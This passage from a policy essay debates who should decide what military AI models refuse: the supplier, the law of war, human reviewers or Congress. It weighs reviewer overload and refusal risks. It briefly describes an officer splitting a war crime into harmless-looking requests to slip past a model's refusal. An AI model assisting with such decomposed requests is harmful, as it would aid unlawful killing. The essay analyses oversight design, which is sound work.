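Khlaaf also calls it worrying that companies can make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including targeting recommendations and the guardrails that limit what a state's military can do. If she is right, a company shouldn't decide on its own what a military model refuses. The Wire, an Indian news site, draws this conclusion about Anthropic. It argues that by training a model to refuse autonomous targeting, the unelected company makes a judgement about permissible force that states used to make when they negotiated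 treaties.

However, removing the refusals wouldn't give the decision back to the state. When a model ranks ten buildings for attack, the order depends partly on how its maker trained it to weigh military value against danger to civilians. The company therefore still influences the choice of target, and less visibly than it would with a refusal.

Khlaaf's two views are consistent if she wants states to write the guardrails and companies' models to stay out of targeting. But until a state writes those guardrails, a supplier can't satisfy her on both points, because keeping its own refusals restricts the state's use of force and dropping them removes a safeguard.

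### Refusing only what is clearly unlawful

One compromise is to give the model roughly the soldier's duty, so that it would refuse to help kill prisoners but would assist with anything arguably legal. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, discuss several possible grounds for a future robot to refuse an order. The order might be manifestly unlawful, break humanitarian law in some less obvious way, violate a country's rules of engagement, or seem immoral. Manifest unlawfulness is the narrowest ground and the easiest to reconcile with democratic control, because the model would be applying public law rather than its maker's opinions.

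A model that refused only clear crimes might prevent little, the former CIA lawyer's essay suggests. The lawyer argues that hardly anything in national security is definitely illegal, because courts have decided so few cases. A war crime by a foot soldier is an exception. But the lawyer thinks the government could make a respectable legal argument for placing autonomous drones in every country, with orders to kill that country's leader whenever the drones calculated that this would benefit the United States. The model might help plan such an operation because it wouldn't be clearly illegal.

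For this compromise to work, military lawyers would have to write down which acts are clearly unlawful, and someone would have to test the model on pairs of similar lawful and unlawful requests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) offers part of a method by placing language models in simulated conflicts and measuring, among other things, how often they choose civilian targets. A supplier would also need to test what a model does when an officer splits a crime into harmless-looking requests, such as one for the guard schedule and then one for a quiet place to dig.

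### Flagging the request to a person

The model could instead alert someone. It could answer at once and report the request for later review, or hold its answer until a reviewer approved it. Answering at once addresses Michael's concern about a refusal during a raid, but the report may arrive after the strike. If the model waits, the officer is in effect refused until the reviewer decides.

The reviewer can't be the officer who made the request or anyone whose promotion depends on that officer. A military lawyer could find out what had happened at the hospital more easily than the model could and, unlike a company's employee, would be part of the government.

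Too many false alarms could defeat the system. Suppose staff send 10,000 requests a day, 20 of which are improper, and the model flags all 20 along with 300 harmless ones. At five minutes per request, reviewers would spend a total of about 27 hours a day on the flagged requests and find nothing wrong with 15 out of every 16. After a month of this, they would probably start approving requests without reading them closely.

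War makes this worse. The Cove, an Australian Army site, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on AI target recommendations that they must answer for but can't fully audit. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of its AI tools mentally sharp. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of fighting, forces run through their prepared targets and commanders demand new ones. Reviewers would feel that pressure too. The Pentagon would need enough of them to give each request proper attention, and it could check their work by inserting test requests that they should reject.

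### Limits set by Congress

Congress could decide what military models must decline. This would address Michael's complaint, since he wants elected officials to make the rules, and it would take the decision away from companies, as Khlaaf seems to want. Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* finds that the United States has no clear, enforceable standards for when the military may rely on a language model's output in high-stakes decisions, what testing it must do first, or who is accountable for the harm.

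A law that only required "lawful" use would add nothing to existing law. A useful law would have to name particular acts, such as tracking Americans through purchased phone data without a warrant, and specify whether it restricts the officer, the model or both. If it restricts the model, the model needs a way to check the facts, for example by looking up the warrant in a court's records before it runs the search.

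Somebody outside the chain of command would need the clearance to check compliance and the power to stop a system that failed. One check would not be enough, because a supplier's update could change what the model refuses. The Wire notes that existing legal reviews of weapons don't account for a system that behaves differently in an operation than it did under review.

The former CIA lawyer also wants Congress to act, but thinks Republicans would resist limits on a Republican administration. In the meantime, the lawyer wants contracts to let companies review new uses of their AI and withdraw it from bad ones. That would give suppliers much of the veto that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic.
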